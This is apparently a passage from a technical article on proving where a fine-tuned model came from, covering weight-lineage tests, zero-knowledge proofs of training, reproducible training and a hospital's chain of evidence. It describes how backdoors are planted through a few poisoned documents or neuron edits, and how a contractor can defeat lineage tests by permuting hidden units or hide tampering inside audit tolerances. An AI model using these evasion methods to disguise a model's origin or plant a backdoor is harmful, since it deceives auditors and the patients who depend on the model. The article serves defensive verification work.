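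Cursor's customers learned about the base because of a leftover label. The toolkit in that article, Cisco's Model Provenance Kit of April 2026, is for cases where no such clue turns up. It compares two models and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to share an origin. It first compares their configurations and treats an identical architecture as a match. If the configurations don't settle the question, it compares these features of the weights:

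- how the embeddings of different tokens (the numbers that stand for each token) relate to one another;
- the sizes of those embeddings, which reflect how often each word appeared in training;
- the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- the individual weight values in a sample of matching layers.

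The last comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and about 0 for two unrelated lists. For a sample of a million weights, the similarity between two independently trained models should typically be within about 0.001 of zero. A fine-tuned model's similarity to its base stays well above that range unless fine-tuning changes the weights enormously. If the drift is 1% as large as the base and in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or 0.99995. If the drift is as large as the base itself, the similarity is still 0.71.

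Cisco left the tokenizer out of the score because unrelated models often share one. For example, StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer, although neither descends from the other.

On 111 test pairs, 55 of them related, the kit was right 96.4% of the time. Its recall of about 94.6% and precision of 98.1% correspond to three missed related pairs and one false alarm. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and every quantised copy. Help Net Security reports that all four errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding the vocabulary, and that Cisco considers such cases a fundamental limit of comparing weights.

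One false alarm in 56 unrelated pairs is a good result for a single comparison, but the kit can also search a database of about 150 known base models. At that rate, a model unrelated to all of them would match two or three by accident. The real rate is probably lower, because Cisco chose some of the test pairs to be difficult. Still, a match from a search needs a detailed comparison to follow it up. The first step could also cause false alarms, since somebody could train a new model from scratch with exactly the same architecture as an existing one.

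A match also doesn't show whether the file has been tampered with. ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model descends from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the kit should correctly report the relationship, and a Lazarus edit to a few neurons would hardly change the score. The kit works because its score is insensitive to small changes, which can include a backdoor. The hospital needs the digests to find out whether the file is Alibaba's original.

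### Tests with a known error rate, and how to evade them

Cisco chose its threshold of 0.70 from experience. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the exact probability of a false alarm under stated assumptions. Its method relies on the units in a hidden layer having no natural order. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 5 could just as well have ended up as unit 900.

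The tester measures the similarity between models A and B, then shuffles the units of A at random, adjusts the neighbouring weights so that A still computes the same thing, and measures again. After T shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If models A and B started from independent random numbers, the original order of their units is equivalent to a random shuffle, so it will score higher than all 999 shuffles only once in a thousand tests. If B descends from A, unit 5 in one still corresponds to unit 5 in the other. Shuffling destroys this correspondence, so the original order scores higher than every shuffle and p is 0.001. Training two unrelated models on the same web pages doesn't raise the false positive rate, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the training data. Among the 210 pairs formed from 21 open-weight models, the tests identified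 every related pair.

A contractor who wants to hide the base can shuffle its hidden units before the shuffling test is run. Suppose a hidden layer has two units with weights (1, 5) and (3, −2), negative results become zero, and the next layer multiplies the units by 2 and 4. For the input (1, 1), the units give 6 and 1, and the output is 2 × 6 + 4 × 1 = 16. If the contractor swaps the two units and also swaps the 2 and the 4, the output stays the same for every input. But the cosine similarity between the old and new hidden weights is −0.36, compared with 1 for unchanged weights. The swap defeats a direct comparison of weights, and it also defeats the shuffling test because the original order is already gone.

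Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second test that first runs text through both models and pairs up the units that respond alike. This undoes the shuffling, and it works even when the two architectures differ. For example, it could show how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1-8B to get a starting point for Llama 3.2-3B. The second test's p-values are no longer proven to be valid, although they behaved as expected in experiments. The embedding comparisons in Cisco's kit should also work after hidden units are swapped, but the benchmark pairs that Help Net Security lists don't include a deliberately disguised model.

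None of these lineage tests shows which model came first. Models A and B will match if A is the parent, if B is the parent, or if both descend from a third model. Release dates usually settle this, and an entry in a transparency log can prove that one of the files existed by a certain date.

### Testing through queries alone

Cursor hasn't published Composer 2's weights, so its customers can only send it prompts and can't use any of the tests above. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena showed that prompts can be enough to test whether one model was derived from another. They give the same prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated models, and count how often the suspect picks the same next token as each of the others.

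Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 500. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test detected were real, and it detected 80% to 90% of all real relationships.

The result depends heavily on which unrelated models are used for comparison. If the suspect and the possible parent were both trained on the same unusual data, or on the answers of the same third model, the suspect may agree with the possible parent more often than any comparison model does, which will produce a false match. Long further training can hide a real relationship by reducing the agreement between true relatives. Composer 2 would be hard to test for several reasons. Cursor estimates that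 most of the computing power went into its training after Kimi. The largest models in the 2025 tests had 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Customers also reach Composer 2 through a coding tool that adds its own instructions, so they can't easily give both models identical inputs.

The hospital is better placed because it has the contractor's file and can compare weights directly. Queries could instead help it check whether the hosting firm is running that file. It can run the file on its own machine with a few hundred invented triage notes, send the same notes to the hosted service, and compare the answers. If the firm is running the right file with the same settings, the answers should agree almost every time. A departure from that agreement is much easier to spot than the difference between a parent model and a distant descendant.

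## Can the pre-training of the base be proved?

A signature shows who released a base, and a lineage test can show which earlier model it descends from, but neither shows how that model was trained. A publisher could prove that it trained the base correctly from an earlier checkpoint, but the hospital would then have to trust that checkpoint, just as a proof of fine-tuning requires it to trust the base.

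The chain can end only at weights that contain nothing learned. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and it normally starts from random numbers. If a public rule generates those numbers from a seed s, the finished base is

θ_T = Train(Init(s), D, Π, s)

where D is the training data, Π is the training program, and s also fixes the order of the data. With a proof of this equation, the hospital would have no earlier model to trust. It would still have to judge D, Π and s.

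In 2026, one research group designed a way to prove sampled parts of a very large training run in zero knowledge, and another released a small base model whose training anyone can repeat bit for bit.

### From snapshots to proofs

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save snapshots of the weights during large training runs, so that inspectors could compare them with the trainer's account. The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, in which the trainer hands over its data, code and checkpoints. The verifier then tests whether the checkpoints fit the data, partly by using models' tendency to memorize the most recent training data best. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object that such tests give only probabilistic evidence and can miss a backdoor, which may take very few training examples to plant.

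Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for long runs on models with billions of weights. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could make them affordable:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes one digest that covers a specification of the training step, the dataset and the initial weights W₀. The specification lists every operation, the number formats, the optimiser and the random seed. It stays private.
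2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one full training step on them, starting from W₀, and proves in zero knowledge that the step followed the specification. This is the genesis proof. The trainer can't prepare it in advance, because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will pick.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The hashes form a chain.
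4. A network tap, which is a device that the auditor installs on the cables between servers, separately hashes the data passing through.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals the secret seed that determines which steps, layers and numbers it will check. The trainer reloads the weights it saved for those steps and repeats the calculations.
6. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, compares the repeated numbers with the hashes and recomputes a random sample of them. The final proof is about 200 KB.

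The tap matters because every other record comes from the trainer. A dishonest trainer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place, while its GPUs trained something else. Suppose one server computes a layer and sends the result to another. If the auditor asks for one number from that result, the trainer has to show that the number is part of the layer output it hashed and that it also appears at the right position in the message the tap hashed. But the tap misses data that stays inside a server, and GPUs in the same server exchange a lot of data.

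This proof would cover the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, whereas the proofs of LoRA fine-tuning by Liao and colleagues cover a fixed-point copy. But sumcheck, their shortcut for matrix products, doesn't work with rounded results, so the virtual machine recomputes individual entries. In a model with 405 billion weights, one entry can take 16,384 multiplications and additions, or about 1.5 million constraints at the group's estimate of 90 per operation. The virtual machine checks 4,605 entries per product. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the sample would miss all of them with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

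### What the 2% to 10% estimate covers

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the extra cost for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million:

| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights, on eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes optimised software (a less optimised version adds 1.6–3.3%) |
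| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 TB) | Below 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs for the auditor's challenges | 0.33% | Estimate for one possible mix of checks |

The total overhead is about 2% to 10%. By contrast, a 2025 analysis by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of existing zero-knowledge methods at roughly 500,000 times the cost of training.

Much of the difference comes from checking far less. By the group's figures, proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000, even though the proof only samples entries within the step. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. The group instead budgets $326,000 for 10,610 challenges, only ten of which cover a full step.

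Even $14,000 looks low, because the estimate assumes a step of 2,048 tokens. Most training steps for OPEN-1B, a far smaller model, used 4.7 million. A weight's gradient adds up contributions from every token in the batch, so checking one entry of the gradient takes longer as the batch grows. By a rough calculation, a batch of 4.7 million tokens would make the full-step proof more than 60 times as expensive, unless the auditor also sampled parts of the batch.

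The storage estimate has a similar gap, because a rolling window of 100 steps doesn't let the auditor sample the whole run afterwards. To allow that, the trainer would have to keep about 81 petabytes of weights or save enough checkpoints to rebuild any step exactly.

The group's first aim is to enforce legal limits on training compute. Sampling suits that purpose well because a trainer must cheat on a large scale to exceed such a limit. If it trains on ten times the declared data, two random checks of the input will expose it 99% of the time.

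A saboteur can cheat on a much smaller scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the audit will probably miss a single well-chosen bad step. The Lazarus attack that Microsoft demonstrated changes fewer than ten neurons, so a dishonest publisher could make the change in one step. The auditor could miss it even when checking the right step and the right layer, which has 53,248 neurons in a model this large. With the usual sampling of updated weights, 4,605 random entries would miss a change to ten neurons about 42% of the time.

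Hardware errors also make pre-training harder to prove. The group expects roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and nobody can tell a single one from deliberate tampering. An auditor who treats every mismatch as fraud will accuse honest trainers, but excusing isolated mismatches could let a saboteur go undetected.

### Three years, if the hardest part works

The group estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which means mid-2029. It estimates that the alternative, chips built for verification, would take six to ten years. The shorter estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of gradients backwards through the layers. When the group wrote, nobody had produced one for a complete language model in native floating point. The group's first target is a model with only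 one million weights, and it says that a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force a redesign.

Repeatability may also slow training more at full scale. Developers of very large models often split each matrix across the GPUs in a server, and for training to be repeatable, the GPUs have to add up their partial results in a fixed order. The existing settings that guarantee this order reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss but haven't yet tested it.

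Other researchers in the field are more cautious about zero-knowledge proofs. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on taps and random sampling, but would check the evidence on computers cut off from any network. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on AI safety.)

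Neither plan is close to deployment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists the task of assuring that taps are correctly installed as "not on track", and says that nobody has started attacking recomputation systems to find their weaknesses. Lucid sells verification technology and wants to build the testbed, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request on the charity platform Manifund, describes work that is also at an early stage. The applicant plans to work on theory with Peigné-Lefebvre's group while an implementation team builds prototypes.

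### The bases this design leaves out

The design covers only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The operations in a training step therefore depend on the data, so the trainer can't list them in advance. A proof would also have to show that the router chose correctly for each token, including how it broke ties.

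Donaghy and colleagues name Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM as examples of open-weight models. All four families have used mixtures of experts for their largest models, so the design currently excludes those models.

That is less of a problem for the hospital, because Qwen2.5-7B and the other small models in the triage studies are dense. But contractors often start from an instruction-tuned version, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose publisher used reinforcement learning after pre-training, and the design doesn't cover that stage either. In reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, so the proof would have to show how the model produced them. If another trained model scored the answers, the auditor would also need evidence about that model's training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe both cases as extensions and suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such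 as mathematics.

### OPEN-1B: a base that anyone can re-run

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a base model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can download its training data, its code, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or a CPU and should get the published hash.

This is a stronger property than the repeatability that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need, which only requires the same hardware to give the same answer twice. Different chips give different results for several reasons besides the order of additions. Some round once when they compute a × b + c, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs replace very small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. Platforms also generate different random numbers from the same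 seed. Gensyn's library, RepOps, imposes one convention on every platform, even where a chip could do better.

The order of the data needed the same treatment. Ordinary software distributes documents differently when the number of GPUs changes. Donaghy and colleagues instead define a single sequence of text blocks before dividing the work, so one machine can process the same blocks as the original 48 GPUs and add up the gradients in the same order.

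Donaghy and colleagues say exact replay made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, but their comparison leaves out the hashes that auditors need. With a hash at every step, training OPEN-1B was 6.7 times slower, at 169,400 tokens per second against 1,136,000 for ordinary software on the same 48 GPUs.

At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, replaying a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100 GPU. A step between two checkpoints takes longer, because the auditor must first replay the steps since the last checkpoint to rebuild the weights. Checking a full 100-step interval would take about a day. They expect many volunteers to divide the 80,957 steps among themselves, so a hospital that relied on the combined result would have to trust those volunteers or recheck some of their work.

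It could also pay for a complete re-run. The original training took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $64,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. That is too much for one hospital's triage tool, but a regulator or a group of hospitals could afford it, and everyone who uses the base could rely on the result.

The audit depends on RepOps, which is proprietary. An auditor who uses it without examining it is checking Gensyn's training with Gensyn's software. A deliberate flaw in the library could affect the original run and every replay in the same way. An independent implementation would make the audit much stronger.

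### Open data without exact replay

Several other publishers release their data and training recipes along with the weights. Donaghy and colleagues list OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), Apertus (from a group of Swiss institutions), Marin and Pythia. An outsider can inspect the data and follow the recipe, but will end up with slightly different weights.

The comparison with OLMo 2 1B shows what exact replay costs and what it adds:

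| | OPEN-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 400 billion | 4 trillion |
| Average score on ten standard tests | 50.1 | 61.5 |
| Cost of a full re-run at $2 per GPU-hour | About $64,000 | About $62,000 |
| Result of an honest re-run | The same weights | A similar model with different weights |

The OLMo cost is a rough estimate based on the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured for a similar model with ordinary software on eight GPUs. For about the same money, OLMo's developers can train on ten times as much text.

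A re-run of OLMo is still useful. If the published model had a backdoor that didn't come from the declared data, the re-run model shouldn't have it, so a tester who knew the trigger could try it on both models and compare the results. Without the trigger, the tester would see two models with different weights and similar scores, which is also what they would see if the publisher were honest. The tester could also re-run short stretches of training between checkpoints and accept small differences, but a dishonest publisher could then exploit the tolerance, as with proof-of-learning.

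A hospital choosing a base must therefore weigh auditability against quality. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B came close to much larger models at assigning the exact triage level after full fine-tuning, so a base as small as OPEN-1B might be good enough. But Meta trained Llama on far more text than OPEN-1B had, so OPEN-1B would need its own test. Apertus has a version with 8 billion weights, the size of the largest models in that benchmark, but nobody can replay its training exactly.

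### Who chooses the random numbers?

The genesis proof shows that the trainer ran one correct step from W₀, but not where W₀ came from. A publisher could take a finished model with a backdoor, commit to its weights as W₀, and then train it faithfully on clean data. Every check would pass, and the hospital would again be trusting an unknown checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proving the origin of the initial weights to future work. Proving that origin requires, among other things, an exact public specification of how software turns a seed into weights.

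An auditor could inspect W₀ for signs of earlier training, since trained weights have patterns that random ones lack. This would expose a crude substitution, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in simpler networks, numbers that look random can hide a backdoor. A safer check is to regenerate W₀ from the seed. OPEN-1B allows this because its generator computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so every machine produces the same initial weights.

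The trainer shouldn't choose the seed either. If one seed in a million had a property that helped an attacker, a trainer who could test seeds with little compute could find one in about a million tries. It is unclear how much harm this would allow, but the hospital can't rule it out. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the seed is part of the private specification, so the auditor can't see it.

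Donaghy and colleagues used the seed 42, which programmers pick so often that it arouses little suspicion. But the order of OPEN-1B's data also depends on a hash of each data source's name, so a trainer could keep 42 and get a new order by renaming a source. Nothing suggests that Donaghy and colleagues did this.

A public randomness beacon would remove the choice. One such beacon, drand, publishes new random values at regular intervals. Several organisations generate them jointly, and nobody can predict a value unless enough of those organisations collude. In the full version of their audit protocol, Xia and colleagues use drand to choose which fine-tuning steps to replay. A pre-training run could use it like this:

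1. The trainer publishes a commitment c to the architecture, the code and the data, and names a future beacon value.
2. When the beacon publishes that value, b, anyone can compute the seed s = H(b ‖ c).
3. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.

The commitment has to come first. A trainer who knew the seed beforehand could adapt the data or the architecture to it.

Restarts leave a loophole, because a trainer who dislikes the result could abandon the run and begin again with a new beacon value. Honest teams also need restarts, so auditors can't forbid them. In an earlier run, Donaghy and colleagues saw the gradients begin to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens, traced the problem to a fault in their attention code, and had to fix it. A public log of every start, with an explanation for each abandoned run, would at least show how many attempts the trainer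 had made.

### A faithful run on poisoned data

If a publisher did all of this, the hospital would know that the base came from the declared program, a seed nobody chose, and the committed data. But if somebody had added poisoned documents to the data before the commitment, the model would still have learned from them, as the program specified.

The 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute shows that this may take as few as 250 documents. The researchers pre-trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to train the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor was unreliable with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the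 largest model's training tokens.

Gibberish is a simple response that is easy to learn and measure. A backdoor that makes a triage model underrate chest pain might need more examples, and the study doesn't show how many. It also doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough for models with hundreds of billions of weights, but the hospital's likely base models are within the range of sizes the researchers tested.

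OPEN-1B's data contains 332 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents would be fewer than one in a million. Donaghy and colleagues combined four public collections and relied mostly on the filters that the collections' makers had already applied. Some of those filters are trained models, so the selection of OPEN-1B's data depended partly on other people's models. Donaghy and colleagues concede that an audit doesn't remove biases from the model, but claim that it lets an auditor know with certainty which biases may be present. That claim is too strong for backdoors, because nobody can read 332 million documents and recognise every poisoned one.

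A rule about the data's content wouldn't solve this either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose letting a trainer prove, from a random sample, that a public classifier flags no more than a stated share of the documents. Any limit an honest publisher could meet would probably allow 250 documents, even if the classifier recognised them.

Public data becomes much more useful once somebody suspects a particular trigger. The hospital could search OPEN-1B's training documents for the phrase, find out who contributed the matching pages, and ask a laboratory to retrain the model without them. This run wouldn't need to match the original bit for bit, so the laboratory could use ordinary software, reducing the cost to about $10,000. If the behaviour disappeared, the hospital would know where the backdoor had come from. If a base's training data is secret, only the publisher can run this test.

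## How is evidence about the base joined to a proof of fine-tuning?

A hospital with a signed base model and a proof of fine-tuning still has to check that the proof starts from the weights the publisher signed. The publisher signs SHA-256 digests of the model's files. The proof starts from h₀, a commitment to the weights after someone has converted them to fixed-point numbers. Comparing the digests with h₀ therefore can't show whether they come from the same weights.

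### From the signed files to h₀

If the base is open, the hospital can make the connection itself. It checks the publisher's signature on the files it downloaded, converts them to the proof's format and computes h₀. Both sides must use the same rounding rule and the same order of weights. Writing out a matrix by rows, for example, gives a different commitment from writing it out by columns. *NanoZK*, a system for proving a model's answers, avoids this mismatch by requiring one canonical way to write out the weights.

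The hospital has to work from the files to h₀, because h₀ alone doesn't identify a file. Two files with different SHA-256 digests can have the same h₀, since conversion to fixed point can make different weights equal. Akgül and colleagues recommend 12 to 16 fractional bits for adapters. With 14 bits, the fixed-point unit is 1/16,384. Near 0.001, BF16 values are one-eighth of that unit apart, so several different weights are all converted to 16 units.

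A publisher could save its users this work by signing h₀ too. But Rothblum, a cryptographer who works on proof systems, points out that a hash function designed for proofs is efficient only in systems that use the number field it was designed for. The publisher might have to sign a separate value for each family of proof systems.

### When the base is secret

Suppose the contractor licenses a secret base with 13 billion weights, and the base's publisher has released only a signed SHA-256 digest. The hospital doesn't have the weights, so it can't convert them itself. The contractor must instead prove that it knows a file with that digest and that h₀ was computed from the weights in that file.

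In BF16, 13 billion weights take up 26 GB. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, so the proof has to cover about 406 million blocks. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) reports proving about 42,000 SHA-256 blocks per second on one core of an Apple M4 Max. At that speed, the hashing part of the proof would take 2.7 hours. Each block's computation needs the result of the one before, but the contractor can calculate all these results first and then prove them as a batch.

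That estimate is optimistic. It leaves out the conversion to fixed point, and Rothblum describes Flock as a research prototype that isn't ready for production. The proof must also hide the weights, but 7 of the 15 systems tested in *Benchmarks Report* (2026) don't hide their inputs. The fastest system in the report took 103 milliseconds on an ordinary Apple M1 computer to prove the hash of 2,048 bytes. At that rate, proving the hash of 26 GB would take about 15 days, though this is probably too high because fixed overhead makes up more of the time for such a small input. Even 15 days is less than the 46 to 149 GPU-days estimated earlier for proving a fine-tuning run on a model this size.

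A publisher can make the connection with much less computation by signing a different kind of commitment. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computation it takes to tie a proof about a hidden model to a published commitment. Recomputing the commitment inside the proof made proving take 3.3 to 17.1 times as long, even with a hash function designed for proofs. For a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights, the computation needed more than 4,096 GB of memory and failed.

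Artemis avoids the hashing by using a polynomial commitment. Suppose the publisher commits to the weights 3, 1 and 4 as the polynomial w(X) = 3 + X + 4X²:

1. The contractor commits to the weights it is using inside the proof.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 2.
3. The contractor proves from the publisher's commitment that w(2) = 21.
4. It proves that the weights inside the proof also give 21.

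If the contractor had used a 5 in place of the 4, its own weights would have given 25. For 13 billion weights and a field of 2²⁵⁴ elements, two different sets of weights would give the same value by chance less than once in 2²²⁰ attempts. The real protocol adds a random mask to both values, because revealing the unmasked values over many proofs would leak the weights.

This link made proving 1% to 15% slower, or 3% to 45% slower in a version that needs no trusted setup (a step in which somebody generates secret numbers and must then destroy them). But the link can't start from a SHA-256 digest, so the publisher has to issue the polynomial commitment, and the hospital has to trust that the commitment describes the same weights as the signed files.

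A trusted execution environment (TEE) can instead read the signed files, convert the weights and sign a statement that the files lead to h₀. At the hashing speeds that Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) measured inside an Intel TEE in *Laminator*, hashing 26 GB would take between one and five minutes. The hospital would also have to trust the chip maker.

### Joining one proof to the next

Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes a base model on general clinical text and proves the step from h₀ to h₁. The contractor then trains the result on the hospital's records and proves the step from h₁ to h₂. Because nobody can find two sets of weights with the same digest, the second run must have started from the weights the first produced. The companies don't have to cooperate or use the same proof system, provided both compute h₁ the same way.

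Akgül and colleagues define h_t in two ways, and the difference can keep the hospital from joining the two proofs. If the first proof ends with a digest of the whole chain of steps and the second starts with a digest of the weights, the values won't match.

Digests also have to match exactly. An auditor who replays training with a tolerance will usually end up with slightly different weights, whose digest won't match the recorded one. The auditor therefore has to certify the weights that the trainer recorded, and anything the trainer hid within the tolerance passes to the next link.

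A chain of evidence is at most as reliable as its weakest link, and it can be less reliable because the risks accumulate. If five links each have an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all five are true is about 95%. Most of the risk comes from signing keys, sampled audits, hardware and people, and almost none from the proof systems. If the chain starts with a publisher's unsupported description of its own training, perfect proofs later in the chain don't make that description more credible.

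The same commitments can also be used to answer later questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its data and weights, proves that they belong to the same training run, and later answers auditors' questions with proofs about those commitments. A hospital could use such a system to check, without seeing another customer's training data, whether the data contains a newly discovered trigger phrase.

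### Where the chain breaks

Anything that changes the model after the proof also changes its digest. The contractor's proof applies to a frozen base and a separate adapter, but the contractor may deliver them merged into a single file. If the hospital has the adapter, it can repeat the merge with the same rounding and compare digests. If the adapter is secret, the contractor has to prove the merge too. Developers also merge whole models by averaging their weights, which gives the result two parents, and the hospital needs a separate chain of evidence for each.

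Quantisation breaks the chain even more often, because publishers sign the original model but many people run a compressed copy. Repeating the compression should confirm that the copy came from the signed model, but llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, can produce slightly different files on different platforms. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that one compiler flag removed the differences on every platform tested, with a negligible loss of quality. In September 2026 the change was still waiting for approval and was not the default.

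If compression gives identical results everywhere, the hospital can repeat it on the signed model and require an exact match. Otherwise it has to tolerate some differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Spot checks don't help much. If someone has altered 10 blocks out of a million, the hospital must check about 260,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It also has to authenticate the original weights for each block it checks, and with an ordinary file digest, that requires downloading the whole file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* therefore recommends repeating the full compression wherever possible and using attestation only where it isn't.

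An exact match shows that the hospital has the right compressed file. It doesn't rule out a backdoor that quantisation activates.

Some changes can alter a model's answers without changing its weights. If someone swaps the tokenizer's entries for "urgent" and "routine", for example, the model will receive a different note. The chat template adds markers and sometimes standing instructions around the note, so an altered template can change every answer. The training manifest that Akgül and colleagues describe includes digests of the preprocessing code, but not the template that the host will use later. The hospital should record digests of the tokenizer, template and configuration along with the weights.

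### From the proved model to the one that answers

If the hospital runs its own server, it can compare the digest of the model it loads with the last digest in the chain. A firm hosting the model would have to supply evidence instead, such as a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. In *NanoZK* (2026), the firm publishes a Merkle root of the model's weights, and the proof for every layer uses that root. A firm that secretly substituted or compressed the model would fail the check. The proof keeps the weights secret from the hospital, but the firm still sees the patient's note.

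*zkComposer* (2026) says that such proofs still need substantially more computing resources than ordinary inference. Lycklama and colleagues needed 609 GB of memory to prove an answer from their small GPT-2 model, before adding any link to a commitment.

The proof also covers a quantised version of the model, not the original. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) distinguishes the two, and they can give different answers. If the firm answers nurses with the BF16 model but proves the fixed-point model's output, the proof still doesn't cover the answers the nurses receive.

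### What ZKLoRA proves about an adapter

The contractor might want to keep its adapter secret while the hospital runs the base. Roy, Potash and Villagra (2025), in *ZKLoRA*, designed a protocol for this case, which they also presented as a poster at an ICML workshop. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to zkLoRA, the earlier title of the work by Liao and colleagues.) It works like this:

1. The hospital runs the base on its own machine. At each layer with an adapter, it computes Wx and sends x to the contractor.
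2. The contractor returns BAx, and the hospital adds the two results.
3. Afterwards, the contractor proves that it computed each BAx correctly, without revealing B or A.

The hospital needs one to two seconds to verify each adapted matrix. In a test on Llama-3.3-70B with 80 adapted matrices and an input of only 15 tokens, the contractor's side took an average of 102 seconds per matrix, or a little over two hours in total if it handled them one at a time.

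Roy and colleagues say the protocol verifies the adapter's compatibility with the base and its lineage. The proof establishes much less, because it doesn't include the base's weights, W. An adapter trained on a different base would also pass if its matrices had the right dimensions. The hospital knows which base is in use only because it runs that base itself. Roy and colleagues say the next step towards verifying the whole computation is to add commitments to the base's activations.

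They also don't describe a commitment to B and A. Without one, a short test proves almost nothing. For any 15 linearly independent inputs and any 15 outputs, there is an adapter of rank 16 that maps the inputs to the outputs, so the contractor could choose the outputs first and then find an adapter to fit. The secrecy is also limited, because if a layer takes 4,096 numbers as input, a hospital that sends 4,096 linearly independent inputs can work out BA completely from the answers, however well the proof hides it.

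### Property cards

Hardware can attest more of the chain with much less overhead. Duddu and colleagues' system runs each task inside a TEE and produces a signed "property card". A training card contains digests of the finished model, its architecture, the dataset and the settings. An accuracy card contains the digest of a model, the digest of a test set and the score. An inference card links one answer to a model and an input. The hospital joins the cards by checking that the model's digest is the same on all of them.

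The training card has no field for a base, because training in this design starts from an architecture rather than existing weights. A card for fine-tuning would also need the base's digest. That should be easy to add, since the system can attest anything a Python script can compute. The hospital must also know which script may be used for which claim, so someone it trusts has to review and approve each script.

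Attestation added at most 0.32% to the time for training and 0.35% to the time for accuracy tests. It added 40% to almost 4,000% to the time for a single answer, because the small models answered faster than the hardware could sign. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and using it to sign all later answers. They list the overhead of this method as 0.17% to 1.17%, but their timings give 17% to 117%. The delay of about 30 milliseconds would be barely noticeable with a language model that takes seconds to answer. Their largest model had fewer than 15 million weights and ran on an ordinary processor, so the design still needs testing on large models with protected GPUs.

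### The hospital's completed record

Suppose the triage model has a signed open base, a complete proof of fine-tuning and a quantised copy that the hospital runs itself. The record would look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Who vouches for it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base is the publisher's release | Signature and matching file digests | The publisher | Whether the publisher's file is safe |
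| The publisher trained the base as described | A description, with no proof | The publisher | The data, the training and any earlier model |
| h₀ represents the signed base | The hospital converted the files and got h₀ | The hospital | Nothing more about the base's history |
| Training used the hospital's records | Dataset commitment that the hospital recomputed | The hospital | Whether the records are accurate and free of poison |
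| Training followed the declared procedure | Zero-knowledge proof from h₀ to h₁ | Anyone who checks the proof and its formulas | How the model behaves |
| The delivered file is the proved model, merged and quantised | The hospital repeated both steps and got the same digest | The hospital | Whether quantisation activated a backdoor |
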